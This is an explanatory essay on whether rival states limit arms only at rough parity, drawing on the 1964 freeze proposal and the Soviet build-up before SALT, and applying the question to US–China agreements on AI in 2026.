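# Rough parity as a precondition for arms control, and the US–China gap in AI

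## What does it mean to say that arms control needs rough parity?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to restrain the weapons they hold against each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union applied it mainly to long-range nuclear weapons, above all through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969 and led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. Soviet leaders had turned down an American proposal for limits in 1964, when their forces were far smaller than the Americans'. By the time they agreed to talk, they had roughly caught up. Some officials and historians conclude from this that rivals limit their weapons only when neither is far ahead. This rule matters again because the United States leads China in artificial intelligence, and some people want the two countries to agree on limits on AI.

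The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes. They observed that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither chose, holding down the cost and risk of their competition, and limiting the violence of any war that occurs. The textbook *Does Arms Control Have a Future?* gives a similar definition from another early theorist, Hedley Bull, who included any military restraint between potential enemies that serves a common purpose. Neither definition requires anyone to own fewer weapons. *Arms Control and Disarmament* explains that most arms controllers wanted to make nuclear deterrence (the threat of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking) work better, and only occasionally sought cuts. Neither definition mentions equality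 either, so the parity rule is a claim about when this kind of cooperation happens, and it can be tested against history.

### The weapons

Three kinds of long-range nuclear force come up throughout the Cold War record. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in underground silos and can reach the other side's territory in about half an hour. In the 1970s they were the most accurate missiles either side had, but each side knew where the other's silos were. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are much harder to find. They were also less accurate, and James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary, complained that the Poseidon submarine missile could never destroy a Soviet silo. Heavy bombers take hours to arrive, and their commanders can call them back. Negotiators mostly counted launchers, meaning silos, submarine missile tubes and, in some counts, bombers.

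A warhead is the nuclear explosive that a missile or bomber delivers. Early missiles carried one each. From about 1970 the United States, and then the Soviet Union, developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. An attacker with one warhead per missile uses at least one missile for every missile it destroys, but with three warheads per missile, 100 missiles can aim a warhead at each of 300 silos. MIRVs therefore gave an advantage to whichever side struck first, as *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, also notes.

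An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming warheads. These systems worried arms controllers because a country that could strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles and then shoot down the few fired in return might think it could win.

### Three versions of the claim

The Pentagon history defines strategic parity as a condition in which each side could absorb a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Two forces can meet that test even if they differ greatly in size and makeup. People usually mean something close to this by rough parity, that neither side has a lead large enough to use. The opposite is strategic superiority, a lead that the side holding it believes gives it a military or political advantage.

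Support for arms control depends heavily on whether people believe parity exists, and they can disagree about the same forces. In March 1982 members of Congress introduced a resolution for a freeze, an agreement to stop at present levels, on the premise that the two nuclear forces were in essential parity. The same month, President Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* records both positions.

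People who say that arms control needs parity may mean any of three things. The strict version is that no limit is possible without parity. The Pentagon history comes close to this claim when it attributes the Nixon administration's decision to enter SALT to the arrival of parity.

A more modest claim is that parity makes limits easier to reach. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, said in a contemporary report in *Time* that no significant strategic gap remained and that this would help both countries act on their concern about the arms race. The historian Adam Ulam also noted that Soviet leaders negotiated only once they had a considerable arsenal, but he identified their strained relations with China as a second motive. If both factors pushed Moscow towards talks, parity is only part of the explanation.

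The third version is cynical. A laggard says it wants parity while it catches up, but has no plan to stop there. *The Limits of Arm Control*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, held that the main obstacle to progress was Soviet rejection of parity as the goal. But the American officials in *Time*'s report who favoured arms control thought Moscow wanted parity so as not to negotiate from weakness. An observer can tell a sincere laggard from an insincere one only after the gap has closed, because for years both will keep building and decline to sign an agreement.

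### Why either side might refuse

Much of the case for the parity claim is that a large gap in arms tends to make the two sides want different treaties. If one country has 1,000 launchers and its rival has 400, a freeze keeps the rival at 400 for as long as the agreement lasts. An equal ceiling of 400 forces the leader to dismantle 600. An equal ceiling of 1,000 lets the leader keep all its launchers, but it also lets the rival build 600 more and catch up. So the country behind will tend to want equal ceilings, and the country ahead will tend to want a freeze. If the rival instead has 950 launchers, a freeze and an equal ceiling are almost the same treaty, and the two sides have only 50 launchers to argue about.

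The freeze proposals of the Cold War fit this idea rather well. The Soviet Union rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964, saying it would keep the country strategically inferior. By 1982 the positions had reversed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called for a freeze to take effect as soon as talks began. Reagan, who thought the United States was behind, backed a resolution under which a freeze would follow reductions to equal and much lower levels. Each government chose the formula that suited its own view of the balance. The United States proposed a limit in 1964 while it was ahead, so a leading country does not object to all limits, only to those that would erase its lead.

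*The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, an American essay of the 1970s, answered the laggard's fear by asking whether inferiority is any easier to bear without an agreement than with one that ratifies it. If the leader is building faster, a freeze today may give the laggard the best ratio it will ever get. A laggard therefore has reason to sign if it expects to fall further behind, and reason to wait if it expects to catch up. A real weakness of the parity claim in its usual form is that it covers only the size of the gap, not whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

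The leader's reasoning depends on how useful it thinks its lead is. Ulam thought that beyond a certain number of strategic weapons, having more was meaningless, which implies that a leader could give up the surplus and lose little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (1982) took the opposite view. It dismissed "rough parity" as a buzzword and held that American nuclear forces had to be able to make up for a disaster in a local war, which a force merely equal to the Soviet one might not be able to do. President Trump applied the leader's logic to AI in September 2026. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

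Even if the leader wants limits, the laggard may read the offer as a trick. In an essay that month, the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for slower AI development. The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

### Limits on capability and other agreements

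This reasoning doesn't apply to agreements that leave both arsenals unchanged, such as a hotline between two capitals, because the laggard fears no lock-in and the leader gives nothing up. Specialists call such steps confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) separates them from traditional arms control because they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions. Schelling and Halperin's definition covers both, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they debate whether "arms control" needs parity. The claim that it does is only interesting for limits on capability, where a state gives up something it has or would otherwise have built. Even a treaty with numerical limits may not meet this condition, since a ceiling above what both sides planned to build requires neither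 to give anything up.

The United States and China have reached several understandings on AI despite being far from equal. In May 2026 they agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan concludes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that these arrangements are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance between them unchanged and include no means of verification.

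The understanding of November 2026 is a slightly harder case because it restricts how a government may use its AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. But the understanding does not cap how many chips either country installs or how capable its models become, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. So these agreements do not refute even the strict version of the parity claim.

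### The claim applied to AI

The United States is ahead in both AI chips and models. Bessent said China's own chips were "probably many years behind", while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a gap of about seven months between the two countries' best models and expects the incentives to sign an agreement to be sensitive to the size of that gap. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Soon afterwards, the China Books Review essay *Before parity* compared China to the Soviet Union and concluded that serious talks about controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". Until then, it advised, the United States should restrain its use of the lead and cooperate conditionally. The essay's conclusion depends on the history of nuclear weapons being a guide to AI, an assumption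 that needs checking as much as the history does.

One recent model suggests the opposite, that parity in computing power can leave less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) imagines a leader and a follower who both pause AI development, with the follower six months behind. The danger depends on how long one has to notice and respond if the other secretly continues. At the start of the pause, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has fewer of these ideas left to use as it gets closer, and it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and the same six-month lag, it catches up in 4.4 months.

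In the model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating equals the temptation to cheat divided by the time available to respond. Gan's example sets the temptation at 0.383. When the powers are unequal, they have 12 months to respond, so monitoring must have about a 3 percent chance each month of exposing a cheat. When they have equal computing, the time falls to 4.4 months and the required chance rises to nearly 9 percent. The pause then fails, because neither country would pay for more than about 5.6 percent.

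How much this weakens the parity claim depends on what one thinks blocks agreements. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs assume that a country's share of strategic control is the same under a pause as it would be in an open race. That assumption leaves out the laggard's main fear, which is being locked into second place. The model therefore gives a reason to think equality makes an agreement harder to police, but it doesn't show whether an unequal rival would sign one.

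### What would count as evidence

The strict version is the easiest to test, because one good counterexample would refute it. That counterexample would be a limit that made a difference even though the states were far apart when they signed it. The gap has to be measured first, because treating the signing itself as proof that the states had reached parity makes the claim impossible to refute. The Pentagon history's definition is useful here because one can ask whether each side could retaliate after a first strike without knowing whether it later signed anything.

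A counterexample would not refute the modest version, that arms limits are more common, or cover more, when the gap is small. To test it, we have to check whether the record shows that pattern and whether something else explains it, such as the Soviet quarrel with China. There are too few cases to expect a precise answer.

The best evidence against the cynical version would be a laggard that caught up, signed an agreement and then stopped building up its arsenal. Soviet conduct after 1972 is ambiguous. The Soviet Union went on to build larger and more accurate missiles, but the first SALT agreements allowed modernization and did not limit MIRVs, and the Americans took advantage of this too.

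The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI capability, and public statements are weak evidence because they commit leaders to little. China's response to a specific offer would be better evidence. If Chinese leaders rejected a freeze but accepted an equal ceiling on computing power, that would fit the launcher arithmetic. If they rejected both, the obstacle would probably be something else, perhaps the inspections.

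## Why did Moscow reject the American freeze proposal of 1964?

Moscow probably rejected the freeze mainly because it would have held Soviet long-range forces at a fraction of American strength. Soviet diplomats mostly raised other objections, about inspection and West Germany, and they seem to have meant some of them. Washington likewise rejected several proposals that year that would have ended its lead.

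President Lyndon Johnson proposed the freeze on 21 January 1964, in a message to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The two superpowers had set up the committee in 1961, with five seats for each alliance (France left its seat empty) and eight for nonaligned countries. Both had given it plans for "general and complete disarmament", but talks on those plans had stalled. The freeze was a smaller step that might succeed on its own. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the American office responsible for such negotiations, wrote in a classified history of the Johnson years that it had first wanted a 30 percent cut in nuclear delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). It could not win approval for the cut inside the government, and the freeze came out of that argument.

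### What the freeze would have covered

Johnson invited the Soviet Union to explore a "verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics" of strategic nuclear vehicles, both offensive and defensive. The freeze would have stopped either side from adding missiles and made it harder to replace old ones with better ones. Because it included defensive vehicles, it covered ABM systems, but it did not cover tactical missiles, which have shorter ranges.

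In mid-1964 the American Committee of Principals, where the heads of the departments concerned settled arms control policy, had still not agreed on much of the rest. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* lists four open questions: how to control launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, which ABM systems to include, and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance. The committee also declined to add guidance systems and re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) to the list of controlled components. MIRVs, one of the biggest changes in missiles of the following decade, depended on both, so the freeze might have done little to stop them.

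The freeze would have preserved a balance that strongly favored the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum from the Secretaries to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, April 24* puts the American lead in ICBMs at about three to one in 1962 and projects about four to one for 1963. The United States also had more bombers. The Soviet Union had a decisive lead only in medium-range missiles, which threatened American allies in Europe and Asia but could not reach the United States. If the 1963 ratio still held in 1964, a freeze would have left Moscow with about one ICBM for every four American ones.

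A lead of that size had a possible military use. An American planning paper in the National Security Archive assigned only some of the missiles and bombers to "assured destruction", the retaliation meant to deter an attack. The rest could help limit damage to the United States by hitting enemy missiles and bombers before they left the ground. Soviet planners had reason to dislike a treaty that would have fixed the number of their launchers and left the Americans several missiles for each one.

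But American officials expected the negotiations to last three or four years, so Moscow would also have had time to improve the ratio before a freeze fixed it.

### The objections in Geneva

Soviet diplomats first objected to the multilateral force (MLF), a planned fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The crews would include West Germans, and Moscow feared that this would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American officials had agreed that the freeze must not interfere with the MLF. They expected little difficulty, since the fleet might well exist before the negotiations ended. The proposed freeze therefore left room for a Western force that had not yet been built.

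This was a near-term prospect. In July 1964, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that an experiment had begun on an American destroyer with sailors from seven NATO countries, including West Germany (*Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Meeting*, 1964).

The Soviets also questioned why the proposal excluded tactical missiles. The United States kept nuclear weapons on allied territory close to the Soviet Union, which had no comparable bases near the United States. A weapon that American negotiators called tactical could therefore threaten the Soviet homeland.

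The third objection was to inspection. In August 1964 the American ambassador, Clare Timberlake, presented a plan for verifying the freeze. It did not require verifying how many missiles each side already had, a sticking point in earlier talks, but the Soviets still considered the inspections excessive. Tsarapkin hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans dropped the inspections, but he made no counterproposal.

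According to the agency's history, the Soviets generally reserved judgment until they had seen Timberlake's plan, but they had objected to inspection before then. In March Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, discussed visits to closed nuclear plants with an American official. According to a note in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he described traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament". On 16 July Tsarapkin applied the same principle to the freeze, telling the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that it would set up control "not over disarmament, but over armaments". He said inspectors could uncover a country's whole defensive system, which would help only an aggressor. A less intrusive plan in August might have softened this objection but could hardly have removed it, because a freeze destroys no weapons.

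In the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's summary of its own history, the official Robert Lambert concluded that the Soviet Union "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". He did not mention any of the three objections in that conclusion. He thought the same reluctance explained the Soviet position on general disarmament, where the United States wanted both sides to cut by equal percentages.

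### The Soviet proposals that Washington refused

Equal percentage cuts don't change the ratio between two sides' forces. If one side has 400 missiles and the other 100, a 30 percent cut leaves 280 and 70, which is still four to one. The original Soviet plan of March 1962 would instead have abolished all nuclear delivery vehicles in the first stage of disarmament. That September, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that each superpower could keep a limited number of ICBMs and defensive missiles until the end of the second stage, and a year later he extended this to the end of the whole process. Diplomats called the remaining force a "nuclear umbrella".

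The Americans gathered from Soviet statements that the umbrella might allow each side fewer than 100 delivery vehicles. If each side kept 80, the country with 400 missiles would destroy 320 and the country with 100 would destroy 20, leaving them equal.

American officials took Gromyko's proposals seriously. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*, William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, told the committee that the proposals were a substantial change and that the United States had tried at every opportunity to get the Soviets to elaborate. Moscow made one concession on inspection, offering to let inspectors see the declared missiles at their launching sites. But this gave no assurance against hidden missiles, which matter more when the legal forces are small. Fifty concealed missiles would add an eighth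 to a force of 400 and more than half to a force of 80.

The United States had a more basic objection. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency states that Washington opposed the plan because it would have upset the military balance, ended American nuclear superiority and removed foreign bases before any international peacekeeping machinery existed. American officials also believed the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces, so with equal nuclear forces and no bases abroad, the West might have been worse off overall.

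The argument ended in a dispute over procedure. The Soviets would not set up a working group on the umbrella or give exact numbers until the West accepted the principle, and the West refused to accept it in advance. In September the Czechoslovak delegate, Klusak, defended the Soviet position in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964). He argued that preserving a "military balance" had nothing to do with disarmament, and that percentage cuts might give one side an advantage at the expense of the other's security. This was about as close as the Soviet side came in these debates to complaining publicly about the ratio.

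The two sides had a similar exchange over bombers. In 1963 the United States had suggested that the two countries destroy medium bombers, American B-47s and Soviet Tu-16s, at 30 a month for two years. Both types were becoming obsolete, but burning them would have given the two sides some practice in verification. Moscow answered that this was not serious disarmament and proposed in January 1964 to scrap all bombers. Tsarapkin told the committee that the powers with the greatest military potential should go first and that international inspectors could watch. The United States, which was ahead in bombers, would not give them up separately from other weapons. It dropped its own offer after 1964, though the Pentagon kept the retired B-47s in storage until 1967 in case somebody revived the offer.

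Washington also rejected a freeze on nuclear weapons in Central Europe, which Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, had proposed for the two Germanies, Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union then had no nuclear weapons in the area, so the limits and inspections would have fallen on NATO. Washington objected that the plan restricted NATO's forces without comparable restrictions on Soviet forces in the western Soviet Union. Moscow could have objected to Johnson's freeze on much the same grounds.

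### The halt in fissile material

Johnson's message also renewed an older American offer to stop producing fissile material for weapons. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs to explode. The United States presented the freeze in Geneva as a companion to this cutoff, and Moscow rejected both.

American officials had long valued the cutoff partly because it would keep the United States ahead, and they said so in documents published by Burr (2010) in *We can't go on the way we are*. In 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the National Security Council that the United States had a ten-to-one stockpile advantage and that a cutoff would preserve it. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, calculated that a cutoff beginning in July 1963 would leave the United States with three times as much material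 as the Soviet Union.

In February 1964 Tsarapkin privately asked Foster why the Americans expected Moscow to accept when the United States had been producing the material for five years longer. Foster replied that the United States had offered to compensate by transferring more of its stock to peaceful uses than it asked of the Soviets. By 1969 the proposed ratio of American to Soviet transfers was 60 to 40, which would not have closed a three-to-one gap. If the United States had 300 units and the Soviet Union 100, transfers of 60 and 40 would leave 240 and 60, and the ratio would rise to four to one.

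Officially, the Soviet Union objected that a cutoff might reveal the size of the stockpiles and endanger Soviet security. American intelligence had already suggested another reason in 1961, that the Soviet Union had not yet produced as much material as it wanted. Burr similarly concludes that Moscow would not accept a cutoff until it had caught up. He compares this with Pakistan's obstruction of talks on a worldwide cutoff in 2010, when it lagged behind India.

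American officials disagreed about whether Moscow could catch up by waiting. In 1963 Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, thought Washington could persuade the Soviets to accept the cutoff, because they must realize that they could not overcome the American advantage in that decade and probably not in the next. But in 1964 the Joint Chiefs warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a cutoff might one day no longer benefit the United States, especially if the country decided to deploy ABMs. By October 1965 the arms control agency thought the Soviets could catch up during the 1970s.

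The United States lost enthusiasm for the cutoff as its lead narrowed. When the agency asked the Joint Chiefs to endorse it again in 1968, they answered that they could not rule out a significant disadvantage to the United States. Glenn Seaborg, who then headed the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the proposal had lost its appeal because the American advantage in stockpiles was shrinking so quickly.

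### How well the explanations fit

Lambert's verdict is an American inference, and Soviet officials' statements at the time support it only indirectly. When Tsarapkin attacked the freeze in July, he did not complain about the ratio, but a superpower would be reluctant to tell a room full of other governments how far behind it was. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told Western negotiators in Moscow that he had quite enough missiles. Tsarapkin's remark to Foster is better evidence because he made it in private, but it concerned fissile material, not launchers. Officials made all these statements to foreigners, so they don't reveal what Soviet leaders said to one another.

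The inferiority explanation fits the pattern of the proposals. Moscow refused the freeze, the cutoff and equal percentage cuts, all of which would have kept it behind, and it proposed the umbrella and the abolition of bombers, which would have brought the two sides closer to parity. Its January 1964 proposal that all countries cut their military budgets by 10 to 15 percent fits less well, because it would have preserved the ratio of spending. But nobody could have checked the Soviet cut, since the published Soviet military budget consisted, as an American official pointed out, of "sixteen words and one sum".

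Moscow did fear West Germany, and at the end of 1964 Gromyko warned the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union would treat the creation of the MLF as a hostile act. This fear mattered most in the nonproliferation talks, where the MLF was the main dispute. It explains much less about the rejection of the freeze, because Moscow also refused the cutoff, which had no direct bearing on who would control NATO's weapons.

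Propaganda played a part on both sides. Burr regards most of the disarmament proposals of the period as impossible to negotiate, and in one of his documents, from 1961, an American planner expects a cutoff proposal to make no progress with the Soviets but to improve the country's "public posture". Propaganda helps to explain why governments made offers that they expected their rival to refuse, but not why the rival refused them.

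The strongest alternative to the explanation that Moscow rejected the freeze because it was behind is that it wanted to keep inspectors out. The Soviet Union accepted a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 that needed no international inspection. In April 1964 it announced cuts in its production of fissile material alongside the United States and Britain, again without inspection, though American officials doubted that it made all the cuts. It also had some reason to suspect inspectors, since President Eisenhower had privately counted "broad access all through the Soviet Union" among the benefits of a cutoff in fissile material production.

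The Americans also had secrets to protect. Before Johnson sent his message, his advisers worried that foreign inspectors at a closed reactor in South Carolina might learn the design of four others that were still running. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* records that this would not be a problem if the inspectors only stood in the doorway or monitored the electricity supply.

Still, Moscow was willing to let inspectors watch the destruction of bombers and visit declared missile sites under the umbrella plan. It objected to being inspected while it remained behind, with no disarmament in return. Secrecy and inferiority are hard to separate as reasons for the rejection, because inspection is more dangerous for the weaker side. If a country has few missiles and its rival has several for each of them, the rival can carry out a first strike much more easily once it knows where they are.

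An offer of a freeze without inspectors would have helped to show whether Moscow objected to inspection or to being locked into inferiority. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted such an offer after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. It proposed a two-year halt in building new land-based ICBM and ABM sites, which each country would verify by its own means. It left out missiles at sea, partly to keep the MLF out of the discussion. If Moscow had refused this too, neither inspection nor the MLF would have been much of an excuse, and the ratio would have been the obvious reason. But the Committee of Principals approved no new position at the time. The freeze that Moscow did reject would have both locked in its inferiority and admitted inspectors, so the case is consistent with the strict version of the parity claim but does not cleanly test it.

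## What changed between 1964 and 1969?

By the time SALT opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had built more than 800 new ICBM launchers and matched the United States in that one category. The United States had also stopped insisting on inspectors. The build-up probably mattered more, because when the United States offered talks in March 1967 on limits it would verify without inspectors, the Soviet Union was still well behind and did not reply.

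### The Soviet build-up

The American ICBM numbers below, and the Soviet ones for 1966, 1969 and 1970, are approximate figures from Russian Warrior's *The Strategic Rocket Forces*, an unofficial website. The Soviet numbers for 1964 and 1965 come from a declassified intelligence estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviet number for mid-1967 and most of the submarine missile numbers come from *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967), a top-secret State Department staff paper. For 1968, American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* gives 858 Soviet ICBMs, while a White House memorandum described in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) gives 900.

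| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US submarine missiles | Soviet submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 834 | 205–235 | – | about 100 |
| 1965 | 854 | 250–350 (forecast) | – | about 100 |
| 1966 | 904 | 300 | – | about 100 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 536–566 | 656 | about 105 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 858–900 | 656 | – |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,050 | 656 | – |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 656 | – |

The United States had almost four ICBMs for each Soviet one in 1964, about two in 1967 and one in 1969. American numbers stopped rising because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had capped the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at 1,000.

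The new Soviet missiles were also much harder to destroy. In mid-1964 two thirds of the Soviet ICBMs stood at unprotected sites. The later ones went into hardened silos, spread out so that an attacker had to hit each one separately. The State Department study estimated that if the United States struck first in early 1965, the surviving Soviet weapons could have killed 25 to 35 million Americans. By the end of 1967 the figure was 80 to 100 million.

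The same study, from December 1967, predicted that the Soviet Union would match the United States in ICBM launchers within a year and pass it in total megatonnage, the combined explosive power of its long-range weapons, in 1968 or 1969. The Soviet Union reached parity in launchers slightly later than predicted, but the megatonnage forecast seems to have been right, since Time reported in November 1969 that the Soviet lead was "enormous".

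The longer forecasts were much too low. The study's highest projection for 1976 was 1,482 Soviet ICBM launchers, but the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) lists 1,527 operational by May 1972 and 91 more under construction. In 1961 the Air Force had made the opposite mistake, believing that the Soviet Union had at least 120 ICBMs when the later count was four.

### Why Washington expected Moscow to stop

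The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a review of the agency's old estimates, attributes the low forecasts to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. McNamara and President Johnson made a similar mistake. Cameron's *The Double Game* (2017) traces how Washington moved from nuclear superiority to arms control based on parity, and two of its chapters cover what the Johnson administration expected of Moscow.

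According to *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*, McNamara reasoned that the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States in retaliation, so it had no need to pursue parity. This belief suited an administration that wanted to keep its nuclear superiority while holding down military spending to pay for its social programs. *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* adds that Johnson and McNamara thought an arms race would strain the Soviet economy so badly that Moscow would rather concede superiority.

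Cameron calls this economic determinism, the assumption that any modernizing country would put living standards ahead of its other goals, as Americans imagined they would themselves. He sees similar thinking behind the American bombing of North Vietnam. In both cases Washington expected material pressure to change a rival's mind, and it did not.

The CIA's review concludes that Soviet military policy eventually destroyed the country's economy. But Soviet leaders were willing to bear the economic strain for a long time, partly because of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, they resolved after the crisis never again to face the Americans from a position of weakness.

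Cameron argues that when Moscow did not accept inferiority, the White House could not agree to talks based on parity because it feared the reaction at home. The records of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency support him. The agency tried and failed to remove references to American nuclear "superiority" from a major speech by McNamara in September 1967. In the spring of 1968, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted any agreement to preserve an overall American lead in numbers.

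### From the first approach to Helsinki

The Americans wanted above all to limit ABMs. William Foster had already raised the idea with Anatoly Dobrynin over lunch on 16 January 1964, five days before Johnson proposed the freeze. According to Dobrynin's memoir, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster suggested that both countries give up large ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in strategic arms talks, recalls that the Soviet attitude then was "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

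The question became urgent in November 1966, when McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was starting to deploy ABMs. In December, Dobrynin indicated that Moscow would discuss them if the talks also covered offensive weapons, and Washington soon agreed. But in February 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told reporters in London that defensive systems prevented deaths and did not cause the arms race. At the end of the month, Andrei Gromyko gave the American ambassador a statement accusing Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. Gromyko wanted both sides to cut offensive weapons to strictly limited numbers, much as in his nuclear umbrella proposal.

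Gromyko's statement is better evidence of what Moscow disliked about American proposals than anything Semyon Tsarapkin said about the freeze in 1964. Gromyko was speaking privately about strategic weapons, and he came very close to complaining directly about the ratio. The Americans understood him that way and replied in March that they did not want to "freeze an advantage to one or the other side". They also suggested starting talks in Moscow on 12 April, the offer that Moscow left unanswered.

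In June, Johnson and McNamara pressed Kosygin again at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that each side's defenses would provoke the other into building more missiles. Kosygin was unprepared for the subject, and the National Security Archive describes him as "bemused". According to the arms control agency's history, he was also shocked to hear that offensive weapons were more cost-effective than defensive ones.

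Johnson tried again in January and May 1968. He left specific terms out of the May letter, although some advisers wanted an outline. On 27 June Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss strategic weapons, and on 1 July Johnson said that the two governments would hold talks on offensive and defensive systems. On 20 August Kosygin proposed that the talks begin in Geneva on 30 September. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the same day, and Washington shelved its announcement of the talks and a summit.

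The two governments kept exchanging drafts of general principles that autumn. Moscow wanted an agreement that gave neither side a military advantage and assured "equal security" for both. The US Defense Department tried to delete "equal", which it suspected might mean equal numbers. Other officials pointed out that the two countries had already accepted the idea in a 1961 joint statement, so Washington settled for "security should be assured equally for both sides".

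On 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, the Soviet foreign ministry said it was still ready to talk. The negotiations opened in Helsinki on 17 November.

### How equal were the two sides in July 1968?

When the Soviet Union agreed to talks, it had about 85 percent as many ICBMs as the United States. If its submarine force was still about the same size as in 1967, it had roughly 1,000 land- and submarine-based long-range missiles, against 1,710 American ones. It was also far behind in bombers and warheads. The parity claim is therefore false if it requires equal numbers before negotiations can begin.

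The Department of Defense's test of parity, whether each side could still retaliate after a first strike, is less demanding. We can estimate when the Soviet Union passed it from the State Department study. In 1967 American planners thought that deterring Moscow required being able to kill at least 20 percent of the Soviet population. The 25 to 35 million American deaths estimated for early 1965 would have been 13 to 18 percent of a population of roughly 200 million, and the estimate for late 1967 would have been 40 to 50 percent. If the same 20 percent threshold is applied to the United States, the Soviet Union reached parity between those two dates.

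The Soviet Union may have gained the ability to retaliate quite early. Calculations by the Joint Chiefs in the same study show deaths after an American first strike rising from 28 million in January 1965 to 76 million a year later, when the United States still had about three times as many ICBMs. This supports the view that parity came before the talks, but it doesn't explain why Moscow kept building and didn't agree to talk for more than two years after it could already retaliate.

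Soviet leaders evidently wanted more than the ability to retaliate. A working paper in the State Department study inferred at the time, from the size of the Soviet force, that Moscow had decided some years earlier to go beyond minimal deterrence. In mid-1968 the Soviet Union was about a year away from matching the American ICBM force and was still building, while the Americans had stopped. Because negotiations would take years, a government in this position could begin talks while behind and expect to be level, or ahead in some categories, before it signed anything.

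That reading keeps the parity claim only by changing it into a claim about where the balance was heading. It also makes the July 1968 agreement less impressive, because Moscow had not accepted any limit or even seen an American proposal. The plan Johnson approved in August would have let the Soviet Union finish the ICBM launchers it was building, up to a ceiling of 1,200, which was more than the United States had. But it would also have frozen missile submarines, when the United States had about six times as many submarine-launched missiles, and it left out bombers and MIRVs. We can't know whether Moscow would have accepted the plan.

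Soviet witnesses disagree about whether the gap had closed by 1969. Georgy Arbatov thought it had. The diplomat Roland Timerbaev, whose account Nazarkin reprints, recalled that the United States still had "a huge advantage in offensive weapons". He gives this as a reason Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons, while Washington mainly wanted to limit missile defenses. If he is right, Moscow hoped the talks would bring it closer to parity. Arbatov was speaking to an American magazine two weeks before the negotiations, when he had reason to present his country as an equal. Timerbaev had less reason to exaggerate Soviet weakness, but he was writing long afterwards.

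### Other reasons to negotiate

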